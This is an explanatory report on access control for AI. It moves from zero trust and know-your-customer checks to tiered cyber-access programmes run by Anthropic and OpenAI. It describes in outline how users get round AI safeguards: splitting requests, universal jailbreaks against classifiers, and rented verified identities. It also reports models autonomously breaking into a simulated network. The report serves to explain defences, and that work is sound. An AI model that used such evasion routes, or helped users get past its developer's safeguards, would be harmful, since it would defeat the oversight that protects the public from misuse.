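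In a later *BeyondCorp* paper, King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) argue that if staff keep renewing an exception, the control is not working and the company should redesign it. They also give users a grace period for noncritical patches before lowering their access, because people look for ways around rules that disrupt their work.

Osborn and colleagues believe that BeyondCorp substantially improved Google's security without making its systems harder to use. They may well be right, but they were judging their own employer's project, and they give no count of successful attacks before and after. Google also had advantages that few companies have, including engineers who could write a new gateway and a replacement for any tool that did not work with it.

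### Decision points and the implicit trust zone

The NIST guide by Rose and colleagues describes zero trust in general terms, so that it fits many products. It divides access control between two components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, monitoring or closing the connection. In BeyondCorp, the access control engine is roughly the decision point and the proxy is the enforcement point.

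NIST further splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the instructions to the enforcement point. Because enforcement is separate, the shop could apply one set of rules at many enforcement points, perhaps one in front of the payment server and another in front of the customer database.

NIST calls the area behind each gate the implicit trust zone, where everyone is trusted because they passed the last check. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have been through security mix freely with each other and the crew, and the checkpoint has no control over what happens. A firewall around the shop's office makes the whole office an implicit trust zone, but placing a gate directly in front of the payment server shrinks the zone to that server.

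Zero trust aims to make these zones as small as possible but cannot eliminate them, so the name is a slight exaggeration. Even the strictest access check eventually lets somebody through, and the company then relies on that person, the device and the software behind that check.

### The trust algorithm

The policy engine makes its decision using a procedure that NIST calls the trust algorithm. Its inputs are the request, including which software sent it; records about the user and their privileges; records about the device; the resource's requirements; and intelligence about current attacks. Companies can combine these inputs in different ways, and NIST draws two distinctions between these methods.

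Zero trust algorithms differ in how they weigh the facts about a request. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and allows the request only if it meets all of them. A score-based algorithm adds up points, weighted by importance, and allows the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the shop awards 50 points for signing in with two proofs of identity, 30 for a fully patched laptop and 20 for a familiar location, and sets the threshold for the payment code at 75. The engineer scores 80 in an unfamiliar hotel with a patched laptop, and gets access. She scores 70 at her own desk with an unpatched laptop, so the algorithm refuses her or gives her read-only access. A criteria-based algorithm that required all three conditions would refuse her both times.

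The score is less strict, which is useful when honest people travel, but it also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A thief in the same hotel with the engineer's patched laptop, her password and her security key would also score 80. Neither kind of algorithm works well at first, and Rose and colleagues expect both to deny some legitimate requests while they are being tuned.

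The other distinction is between singular algorithms, which judge each request by itself, and contextual ones, which also consider what the user has done recently. NIST gives the example of an employee in human resources (HR) who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records in a working day and suddenly opens more than 100. A singular algorithm approves each request because HR staff are allowed to open staff records. A contextual algorithm tracks the number of requests and can raise an alert.

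The alert does not show why the employee opened so many records. A thief may be using the account, or the employee may be working on the annual pay review. A company can respond with something milder than a refusal. In NIST's other example, an accountant tries to open the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognised place, and the algorithm can require stronger proof of identity. This check works well against an impostor with a stolen password, but not against a dishonest accountant, who can supply the proof.

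Rose and colleagues suggest that contextual evaluation can also help against an attacker who stays close to the user's normal behaviour. A limit on daily volume would miss such an attacker. If the HR employee usually opens 25 records a day, a thief could open five more each day without leaving the normal range, and would have 1,250 after 250 working days. Kindervag had called this kind of theft "low and slow". The algorithm would need other evidence to catch it, such as requests for records from departments the employee never deals with.

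Lowering the limit catches more thieves but also interrupts more honest employees. The matching threshold in DLP involves a similar tradeoff, as does judging an AI developer's accounts by their history. Contextual evaluation also takes longer and needs more information. The policy engine has to keep a record of every user's activity, and the enforcement points have to keep sending it the data.

### Limits that NIST acknowledges

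Zero trust is still vulnerable to attackers with valid credentials. Rose and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has an HR employee's login and company laptop, and so may still be able to open the employee database. The login and laptop both pass their checks, even though the wrong person is using them. A malicious employee could misuse their own access without stealing a login or laptop.

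The design does limit the damage, because the same login should give no access outside HR. The attacker cannot move from there to the payment server, as the criminal at the receptionist's computer could. Attackers will respond by targeting accounts that already have access to what they want. An attacker who wants money may find a payments clerk's account as valuable as a system administrator's.

The company's monitoring tools may also be unable to read much, possibly most, of the traffic on its network. Some of this traffic comes from contractors' devices, and some from applications that resist monitoring. The company can still record each connection's source, destination and time, and use machine learning to find suspicious patterns. Securosis compares this to studying an envelope without being able to open the letter. This analysis can reveal that a laptop is contacting a known criminal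 server, but it will often miss a customer list inside an ordinary encrypted upload.

The records used to evaluate context are also valuable to attackers. Stored traffic and scans can reveal how the network is structured, and the access rules show which accounts can reach which data. Rose and colleagues recommend the most restrictive access policies for these records. The logs may also contain private information about employees, so they raise the same privacy concerns as endpoint agents.

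The decision point is another attractive target. An administrator who can edit its rules can let in the wrong people, by mistake or on purpose, and if the decision point stops working, the rest of the company may stop working too. Software that administers the rules adds a further risk. It may sign in with only a secret key, where a human administrator would need a second proof of identity. Rose and colleagues also warn that an attacker might trick such software into granting unauthorized access.

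Zero trust also gives a company only weak control over the public. NIST's principles do not directly apply to a web page that anyone can read without signing in. The shop can require registered customers to choose long passwords and perhaps to confirm their identity with a code. It can also look for signs of an automated attack, such as a sudden rush of requests from unfamiliar browsers. But it cannot manage its customers' phones or require customers to install patches, and privacy law may restrict what it records about them. BeyondCorp's device tiers depended on Google owning or managing the devices.

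### Inspection continues

The main proponents of zero trust thought a company still needs to watch what people do, even if it has good access control. One of Kindervag's three rules was to inspect and log traffic, and Rose and colleagues include monitoring devices, traffic and access requests in the design. They want a company to log and inspect the metadata even when it cannot decrypt the traffic.

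Google also kept its older defences. King and colleagues advise companies to assume that attackers will get past the preventive controls and compromise some machines, so they recommend anti-malware software, restrictions on which programs can run, and logs that an intruder cannot alter. When Google's detection team finds a machine behaving maliciously, the team can remove its trusted status, which cuts off its access to sensitive services. Access control at Google therefore depends partly on what monitoring finds, just as automatic rights management depends on a classifier that reads documents.

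Google set out to remove the privileged internal network and most uses of the VPN that led into it. Zero trust replaced location as a reason for granting access. It supplemented inspection and in one respect increased the need for it, since a contextual algorithm can't work without data about each request.

### Adoption and results

Gartner's *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024) reports that 63% of organisations had fully or partially implemented a zero trust strategy. For most organisations, the strategy covered half or less of their systems and reduced overall risk by a quarter or less. The risk reduction figure is based on respondents' estimates, since a survey cannot measure it directly.

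A more recent survey, Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Zero Trust Report* (2026), found a similar gap between intention and practice. Of its respondents, 82% considered it essential to apply zero trust to network access everywhere, and 17% had fully done so. They rated the effectiveness of their current arrangements at 6 out of 10. The report is HPE-branded, and HPE sells networking and security products, so it benefits if readers decide they need more of them.

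The US Defense Department wanted all its agencies to reach a "target level" of zero trust by the end of the 2027 fiscal year, in September 2027. That level consists of at least 91 capabilities, according to DefenseScoop (2024). By February 2025, the department had completed 14% of the necessary activities across its 58 components, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) names identity management and data tagging as two of the difficulties.

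Data tagging means labelling data so that access rules can depend on what the data is. It resembles what the Jericho Forum asked for in its ninth commandment, and the labelling that office workers neglected under rights management. Nearly two decades after the commandment, a department with an enormous budget was still struggling with data tagging.

The deadline still stood in June 2026, when *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) described an AI tool the Army had built to speed up the work. The 14% figure dates from February 2025, and the department may have moved much faster since. Even 100% would show only that the department had installed the controls, not how many intrusions they had stopped.

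In a practice guide from 2025, NIST describes 19 example zero trust systems that it built with 24 collaborators from commercially available technology. This is good evidence that companies no longer need engineers like Google's to adopt zero trust. The guide doesn't show whether zero trust reduces breaches. That would require comparing similar organisations with and without the controls, or the same organisation before and after, and neither the surveys nor Google's account of BeyondCorp provides such a comparison. The case for zero trust therefore rests mainly on its logic, which is strong for an attacker who has broken into one machine and wants to reach the next, but much weaker for an authorised user who misuses the access their job requires.

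## Know-your-customer checks for AI users

Zero trust works best when a company can manage its users and their devices, which an AI developer that sells to the public cannot do. The developer may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. Banks face a similar problem and use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to verify who a customer is and why they want the service. Several researchers have proposed similar checks for AI, and OpenAI has used some since 2025.

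### The banking model

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from) and terrorist financing. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, published by its Caribbean counterpart, contains the rules on checking customers. Banks may not keep anonymous accounts or accounts in obviously fictitious names. If the online shop opened an account, the bank would go through four steps:

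1. **Identify the customer.** The bank verifies the shop's details against reliable, independent documents and finds out who ultimately owns it. It also confirms that the employee opening the account has the shop's authority to do so.
2. **Establish the expected activity.** The shop explains that it sells shoes and expects about £50,000 a month in card payments.
3. **Examine high-risk customers more closely.** Warning signs include heavy use of cash, an oddly complex ownership structure and links to a country under sanctions. The bank may then ask where the money came from and require a senior manager's approval.
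4. **Keep monitoring.** If £2 million arrives from an unknown foreign company, the payment doesn't fit the shop's profile and the bank should look into it.

A bank that cannot complete these steps should refuse or close the account, and consider reporting the customer to the authorities. Staff must not tell the customer about a report, because a warning could ruin an investigation.

The bank can rely on its earlier check of the shop's identity for later payments unless it has reason to doubt the result, such as a sudden change in how the shop uses the account. BeyondCorp repeats its checks on every request, so it can react faster when something changes.

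Shah and colleagues at DeepMind recount how US bank customers split up their transactions to stay below the $10,000 a day at which banks had to report them, until doing so became a crime. AI users can similarly split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. The researchers suggest that developers likewise penalise attempts to evade monitoring.

### Identity, affiliation and purpose

KYC checks can collect three kinds of proof, and a customer who has one may lack the others.

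Proof of identity ties an account to a real person. The shop's engineer could photograph her passport and take a selfie, and software would compare the two faces. The developer would then know her name and could look for it on sanctions lists. It would not know what she does for a living, and many criminals have valid passports.

She could prove her affiliation with a work email address or a letter from the shop. The developer could then hold an organisation responsible as well as a person, and the organisation knows her far better than the developer does. But the letter doesn't show that the shop wants this particular exploit, or that the shop is honest, since criminals can register companies too.

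A legitimate purpose is the hardest of the three to prove, because it concerns what someone will do later. A written statement of intended use records only what the applicant claims. Some claims are easy to test. For example, the developer could ask the engineer to place a random code on the payment server. Doing so would show that she controls the server today, since the criminal could not do it with only a stolen copy of the source code. Biology has few tests this clear, because a vaccine project and a weapons project may need the same information about a virus.

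### Checks on companies that train models

Two different proposals are called KYC for AI. In one, companies that rent out computing power would check the AI developers who are their customers.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), a paper linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers whose total computation passed a threshold. The threshold would be high enough to exclude everyone but the developers of the most advanced models. The companies would keep records on these customers and report any that matched high-risk profiles set by the government, which could order the companies to deny service.

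Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate a customer's total computation without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over export controls on chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall a shipped chip. The scheme's weakness is that a customer could spread the work over several cloud companies, which would have to cooperate to notice it.

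The United States has not adopted a general scheme of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology as well as exports of it. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

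The department has since issued a narrower rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre serving certain large customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies once these customers get more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres and their suppliers therefore need to know who ultimately owns a large customer, as banks do. Whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer is based and how much computing power it gets, not on what it plans to train.

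None of these measures would affect the criminal who wants an exploit for the shop's payment server, because he or she is using a model somebody else has already trained. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains why checks on users are harder to run. Customers who train large models are few, easy to identify and committed to long jobs. People who use models send enormous numbers of small requests, many generated by software, and can spread them over many accounts.

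### Checks on people who use models

The other proposal is for AI developers to check their own users. Shah and colleagues describe how a developer could review applications to use a model with dual-use capabilities. The developer first decides which uses justify access by weighing their benefits against the ways an attacker could exploit the model. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit plans for dual-use research to a review body at their institution.

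The developer also checks the applicant. It could ask for government-issued ID, search news coverage and lists of known terrorists, and read the applicant's past queries for signs of misuse. Banks ask some high-risk companies for a full list of their owners, and a developer could do the same. After approval, it would watch for warning signs such as a jump in usage or a change in who owns the account.

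*Asymmetry by Design* proposes similar checks for companies that want AI for cyber defence. The developer, or a third party acting for it, would confirm that the company legally exists, assess its security practices and run background checks on the staff who would use the model. For the riskiest models, staff might have to work at secured terminals in controlled facilities.

Both documents describe what developers could do. OpenAI began checking in practice in April 2025. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reports that the company announced on its support pages that organisations might need to complete an ID check to use some future models. Tech Edition's *OpenAI may soon require a verified ID to access future AI models* quotes the company's explanation that a "small minority" of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

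OpenAI's current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, describe two kinds of check. Business verification covers the organisation's legal name, address and official documents, and may include its intended use of OpenAI's products and evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for it. Identity verification requires an original, physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Depending on the product, OpenAI may ask for one check, both or neither. Some products also require a separate review, so a verified customer may still be denied access.

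These checks resemble the first half of the banking model. The identity check alone doesn't establish a user's purpose, so the engineer and the criminal could both pass it with their own passports.

### Know Your Scientist

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, set out a more complete scheme for biology. It covers AI tools that predict protein structures or design new proteins and genomes. These tools could help develop vaccines or make a pathogen more dangerous. They argue that developers rely too much on inspecting content, which works poorly for biology.

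Users can get around keyword filters by choosing other words. A better filter uses homology search, which compares the genetic or protein sequence that the tool produces with a database of known pathogens. This works much like fingerprinting in DLP. But a design tool can produce sequences that resemble nothing in the database, so the filter is weakest on the new designs that cause the most concern.

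Feldman and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence would do in the body, and that doing so might take breakthroughs in several sciences. Until that is possible, any filter will either obstruct legitimate research or let misuse through. They propose that the developer instead assess whether it can trust the user, and they add two layers of monitoring in case that assessment is wrong.

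Under **institutional vouching**, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution instead of going directly to the organisation that runs the tool (the host). The institution confirms the researcher's identity, role and intended use, and checks them against government lists of sanctioned people and terrorists. The host decides which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee or a good record with earlier users, and it would demand more for a tool that designs whole genomes than for a small protein model.

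Sequence screening software compares each output with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match can freeze the output until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer releases virus-like sequences to a user who is developing an influenza vaccine, because that work is expected to produce them, but investigates further if the user's stated project is the analysis of mitochondrial genomes (the small set of genes in a cell's energy-producing parts).

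The host monitors users' behaviour over months for patterns such as repeated matches or activity that doesn't fit the declared project. Software collects the signals, but a person decides whether to suspend the user.

The screening layer still inspects content, so it still misses new designs. Vouching makes it more useful because the reviewer can compare the output with a purpose that someone else has confirmed. If an anonymous user claimed to be working on a vaccine, the reviewer would have little to check the claim against.

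Feldman and colleagues would punish misuse mainly by withdrawing access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for bad users could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share a list of banned users, so that someone banned from one tool could not move to another. The US government already relies on institutions similarly for the most dangerous pathogens. Federal law specifies which pathogens to control and who may never handle them, while each registered laboratory manages everyday access.

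The scheme is plausible, but nobody has shown how well it would work. Universities are used to judging whether a scientist is competent and follows safety rules, but detecting hostile intent is a different task. They also want their researchers to have the best tools, so they may be inclined to approve most requests. The threat of losing access for everyone at the university would counteract this if hosts are willing to ban a major university. The shared list would make bans more effective, but it would also make mistakes more serious, since a researcher wrongly banned by one host could lose access to every tool. Feldman and colleagues leave each host to design its own appeals process.

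### The banking record

Feldman and colleagues call banking's approach a "proven model", noting that banks check every customer and still process huge numbers of payments. This is good evidence that honest customers will tolerate the checks, but the best-known estimates of how much crime the checks prevent are discouraging.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol put the effect of anti-money-laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1% and calculated that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. In 2017 the EU police agency Europol found that investigators followed up only about a tenth of the suspicious transaction reports that banks and other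 firms filed.

These figures are rough because nobody can observe the total amount of criminal money. They may also understate how well the checks work. Seizure totals do not reflect criminals who gave up or had to pay more to launder their money, and a report that nobody followed up was not necessarily a false alarm.

An AI developer might do better than a bank at KYC, because it could limit its most dangerous biology tools to a few thousand scientists and examine each one closely, whereas banks have to serve almost everyone. But the developer's task is harder in another respect, because an attacker may need only a few good answers, while a launderer has to keep moving money, which gives the bank many chances to notice. The experience of banks gives good reason to think KYC is workable on a large scale, but much less reason to think it would stop most determined criminals.

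### Stolen and rented identities

A criminal can pass an identity check by using somebody else's identity. OpenAI asks for an original document and sometimes a selfie, which makes a stolen passport harder to use, and it lets each person verify only one account or organisation. Since September 2026 it has also required hardware security keys from users of its most advanced cyber models, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. The user must have this small device at hand to sign in, so a thief with only the password can't take over the account.

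Forrester points out that if software can keep using a model without a fresh sign-in each time, a thief can still steal the session after the real user signs in. Requiring the key for every request would prevent this but make automation impractical.

Renting an identity is a simpler way to defeat these measures. A willing person shows a real passport, takes a real selfie, registers a real key and then hands everything to the criminal. The limit of one account per person helps a little, because the criminal needs a new accomplice for every account. Otherwise the developer has to notice a change in the account's behaviour, as a bank would. Little public evidence exists on how often people rent out verified AI accounts, so it is hard to say how much these measures achieve.

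### Insiders and front organisations

Some malicious users do not need a false identity. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before prosecutors filed charges, so no court tested the case. If the department was right, the attacker would have passed every identity and affiliation check and had a legitimate reason to work with anthrax.

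Feldman and colleagues reply that behavioural monitoring gives some protection but concede that slow, careful misuse is difficult to detect and that no access control fully solves the problem. Their scheme is meant mainly to deter people acting alone and to make misuse harder.

A government with enough money can go further and set up its own research institution to do the vouching. Feldman and colleagues think AI hosts could learn from banks, which have experience tracing who really owns a company, but they do not expect this to stop every such government.

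### People the checks exclude

Identity checks also turn away honest people. OpenAI accepts ID only from the countries on its list and rejects scans, photocopies and digital ID cards. Staff can't override a failed check or give details of the decision. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complains that OpenAI refused access without a reason or a second chance, even though an outside company had confirmed that their driving licence was genuine. One complaint doesn't show how common this is.

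Having to photograph a document is a barrier for some people. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people using government services, describes a participant who relied on AI to confirm that he had photographed his ID correctly. Forrester says hardware keys are harder to use for people with limited vision or dexterity and may be unavailable in some countries. It suggests software-based passkeys, combined with continuous checks on context, as a more convenient alternative.

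Requiring an affiliation would exclude independent researchers. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider if it vets the person and takes responsibility for any misuse. This helps people who already have contacts at an institution. Feldman and colleagues think few others would lose much, because a biological design is of little use without a laboratory to test it, and most people with a laboratory have an affiliation. The argument is reasonable for biology but much weaker for cybersecurity, where someone working alone with a laptop can find and report a serious flaw.

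Know-your-customer (KYC) checks shut people out if the developer would otherwise serve everyone, but let more people in if it would otherwise refuse everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents KYC as a way to avoid blocking useful science, since a developer can give access to known researchers and withdraw it from anyone who tries to get around the safeguards. OpenAI lets customers who fail verification keep the access they already have, which limits the loss to newer or more sensitive products.

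### Loss of anonymity

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that some people use AI as a therapist or close friend, and that linking these conversations to a verified identity could harm these users in many ways. It also argues that nobody needs a model with dangerous capabilities for therapy. A developer could leave ordinary use anonymous and ask for ID only from people who want help with subjects such as exploits or pathogens.

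Shah and colleagues describe one design in which anyone could use a single model, and the system would check for permission only when a request touched on a dual-use capability. This way of protecting anonymity depends on content inspection, because the system has to read each request to determine when to check. A false alarm could require a novelist asking about poisons to prove their identity.

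A developer could also have an outside company check the documents and pass on only the result, which would keep passport photos away from the chat records. Somebody would still have to be able to connect a user's identity to their chats, or the check would not make anyone accountable. People with a good reason to hide their names from everyone, such as a security researcher investigating their own government's spyware, would therefore have to give up either their anonymity or the more capable model.

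## Tiered access to AI models

Once a developer knows who a user is, it still has to decide how much help to give. A hospital's security team may need to understand the malware on its computers, while a firm that tests power grids by attacking them, with the owners' permission, needs working attack code. Giving both the same access would either block the firm's work or give the hospital attack code it doesn't need.

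Developers therefore sort users into access tiers, levels of permission that set which models a user may reach and which safeguards apply. A tier can change three things:

- **The model.** A vetted user may reach a model specialised in hacking that the public can't use.
- **The safeguards.** Everyone uses the same model, but a vetted user gets answers to requests that the developer blocks for the public.
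- **The form of the help.** A user may receive a finished result, such as a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without any direct contact with the model that produced it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both run tiered programmes for cybersecurity. Anthropic also has one for the life sciences.

### What the tiers restrict

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives an idea of what an unrestricted model can do. The institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete a much easier test, an attack on a small, weakly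 defended network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs of a simulated attack. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, which few criminals would find expensive. But the simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that it could break into a well-guarded real company.

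The institute also ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The public does not get the models in that state, and even approved users get only some of the safeguards relaxed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

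OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. The rating also applies if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

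### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted organisations. The current versions still work this way (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

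When one of Fable's classifiers detects a restricted request, a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series answers instead, and the user sees a notice. This is called a fallback. Suppose the online shop's engineer asks Fable to look for flaws in the payment server's code and then to write an exploit for one it finds. At first, Fable would have redirected both requests to Opus. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version was allowed to search for vulnerabilities but still redirected requests for exploits. Fable would then tell the engineer about the flaw, and the request for the exploit would go to Opus, which has its own safeguards. The criminal with the stolen code would get the same treatment, unless one of the two had an approved account.

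This arrangement gives the public the stronger model for everything outside the restricted subjects. Its weakness is that the model still has the restricted abilities, so anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers has roughly what a Mythos user has. A developer that gives the public a less capable model avoids this risk, because no jailbreak can extract an ability the model lacks.

The split between Fable and Mythos is a form of access control that depends on content inspection. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one before the launch and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect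 them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

The gap between restricted and public models can also close quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. That was above the restricted Mythos 5.1 (61.7%) but below Mythos 5.2 (76.3%). A test of protein design ranked the three models in the same order. A model's place in the product range is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and Anthropic now applies its cyber tiers to Opus and Sonnet, its mid-range series, as well as Mythos.

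### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first restricted release was Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

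The aim was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. The Zero Energy result suggests that at least one competitor, OpenAI, caught up within that time, although it did add safeguards.

A head start is useful only if defenders use it to fix flaws. The count of 10,000 covers all flaws found, whether or not they were repaired, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching them was now the slow part. Glasswing was also far too small, because Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it could not pick that many by hand.

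### The Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic first offered the program free for its Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 the company replaced the single level of access with three tiers and added Mythos. The table gives the main rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of the start of December.

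| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
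| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval for cyber work does not lift the biology safeguards. This applies least privilege by subject, since penetration testing gives someone no extra need for help with viruses that infect people.

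The shop's engineer could apply for Defense Access. The shop would verify its business details, describe its security work and declare that its staff sign in with at least two proofs of identity. It would also have to replace its API keys, the passwords that let software use Claude, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys, and sign-in methods will have to resist phishing, in which a fake login page steals the user's login details.

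With Defense Access, Claude could help her confirm that the flaw is real. Writing a full exploit falls under Red Team Access, which requires an established internal testing team. The shop would have to prove it has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It would also need evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test.

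A shoe shop with one security engineer probably lacks the credentials to qualify for access. Anthropic says a company that relies on outside testers should let the testing firm apply. A small firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent test report or client reference. Larger firms can cite an accreditation or public credit for finding a security flaw.

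The boundary between the tiers is blurred because the most convincing way to confirm a flaw is often to exploit it. Classifiers still have to read the engineer's request and determine which tier it falls under. Anthropic warns that they will sometimes block work that a user's tier allows.

Higher tiers require stricter security from the customer. Red Team users need company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized users need all of these plus malware protection on the devices. These conditions resemble the device checks in zero trust, except that Anthropic asks the customer to declare that the controls exist, while Google could inspect its own laptops.

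### Finished results without the model

A testing firm that works for clients needs a further approval. Under what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude, and the client receives only finished work that they have reviewed, such as a report on a payment server. The client never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) attributes the greatest risk to direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. A tool that only returns patches gives that user much less opportunity to cause harm.

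Anthropic's Claude Security is an example. A customer selects a collection of code, Mythos scans it, and the product lists each flaw with its type, severity, confidence level and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask Mythos follow-up questions. If the customer wants help applying a fix, a model they already have access to does the work, and a person must approve every patch.

This is similar to the server that keeps a confidential document and sends the reader only a picture of the page. Restricting the output removes the most dangerous step from the service, but the result, like the picture, can still be worth stealing. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but the criminal in the running example has a full copy of the shop's code. If the criminal could get it scanned, the list of flaws would show where to attack, and he or she could try to write the exploit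 alone or with another model.

Anthropic has been widening this route. In October it accepted applications only for managed services. By December it also accepted "constrained products", in which customers use software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. These are limited to defensive work. Products that let customers write their own prompts were still not eligible.

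### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) sets out the principle that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products, and has two tiers.

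Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised attacks and vulnerability research. OpenAI uses the tiers to decide which safeguards apply and which models users can access. Approved users get fewer refusals on some ordinary models, and only Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. Using the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires Red access and a separate approval.

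Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects and the user then switches it on for the request. The switch is off by default in OpenAI's Codex app.

The table shows which safeguards would apply if the shop's engineer asked for an exploit for the payment server. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra first and then the less restricted GPT-6 Sol, under the rules OpenAI had published by the end of November 2026.

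| The engineer's status | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Blue, Daybreak on | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| Red, Daybreak off | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Red, Daybreak on | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |

Only the last of the four users gets special treatment with GPT-6.2 Astra. The Blue user has passed a review and switched Daybreak on, but her tier is too low for this model, much as a laptop in a low BeyondCorp tier could not open a sensitive application. She can use GPT-6 Sol instead. The Red user with Daybreak switched off has the permission she needs but isn't using it.

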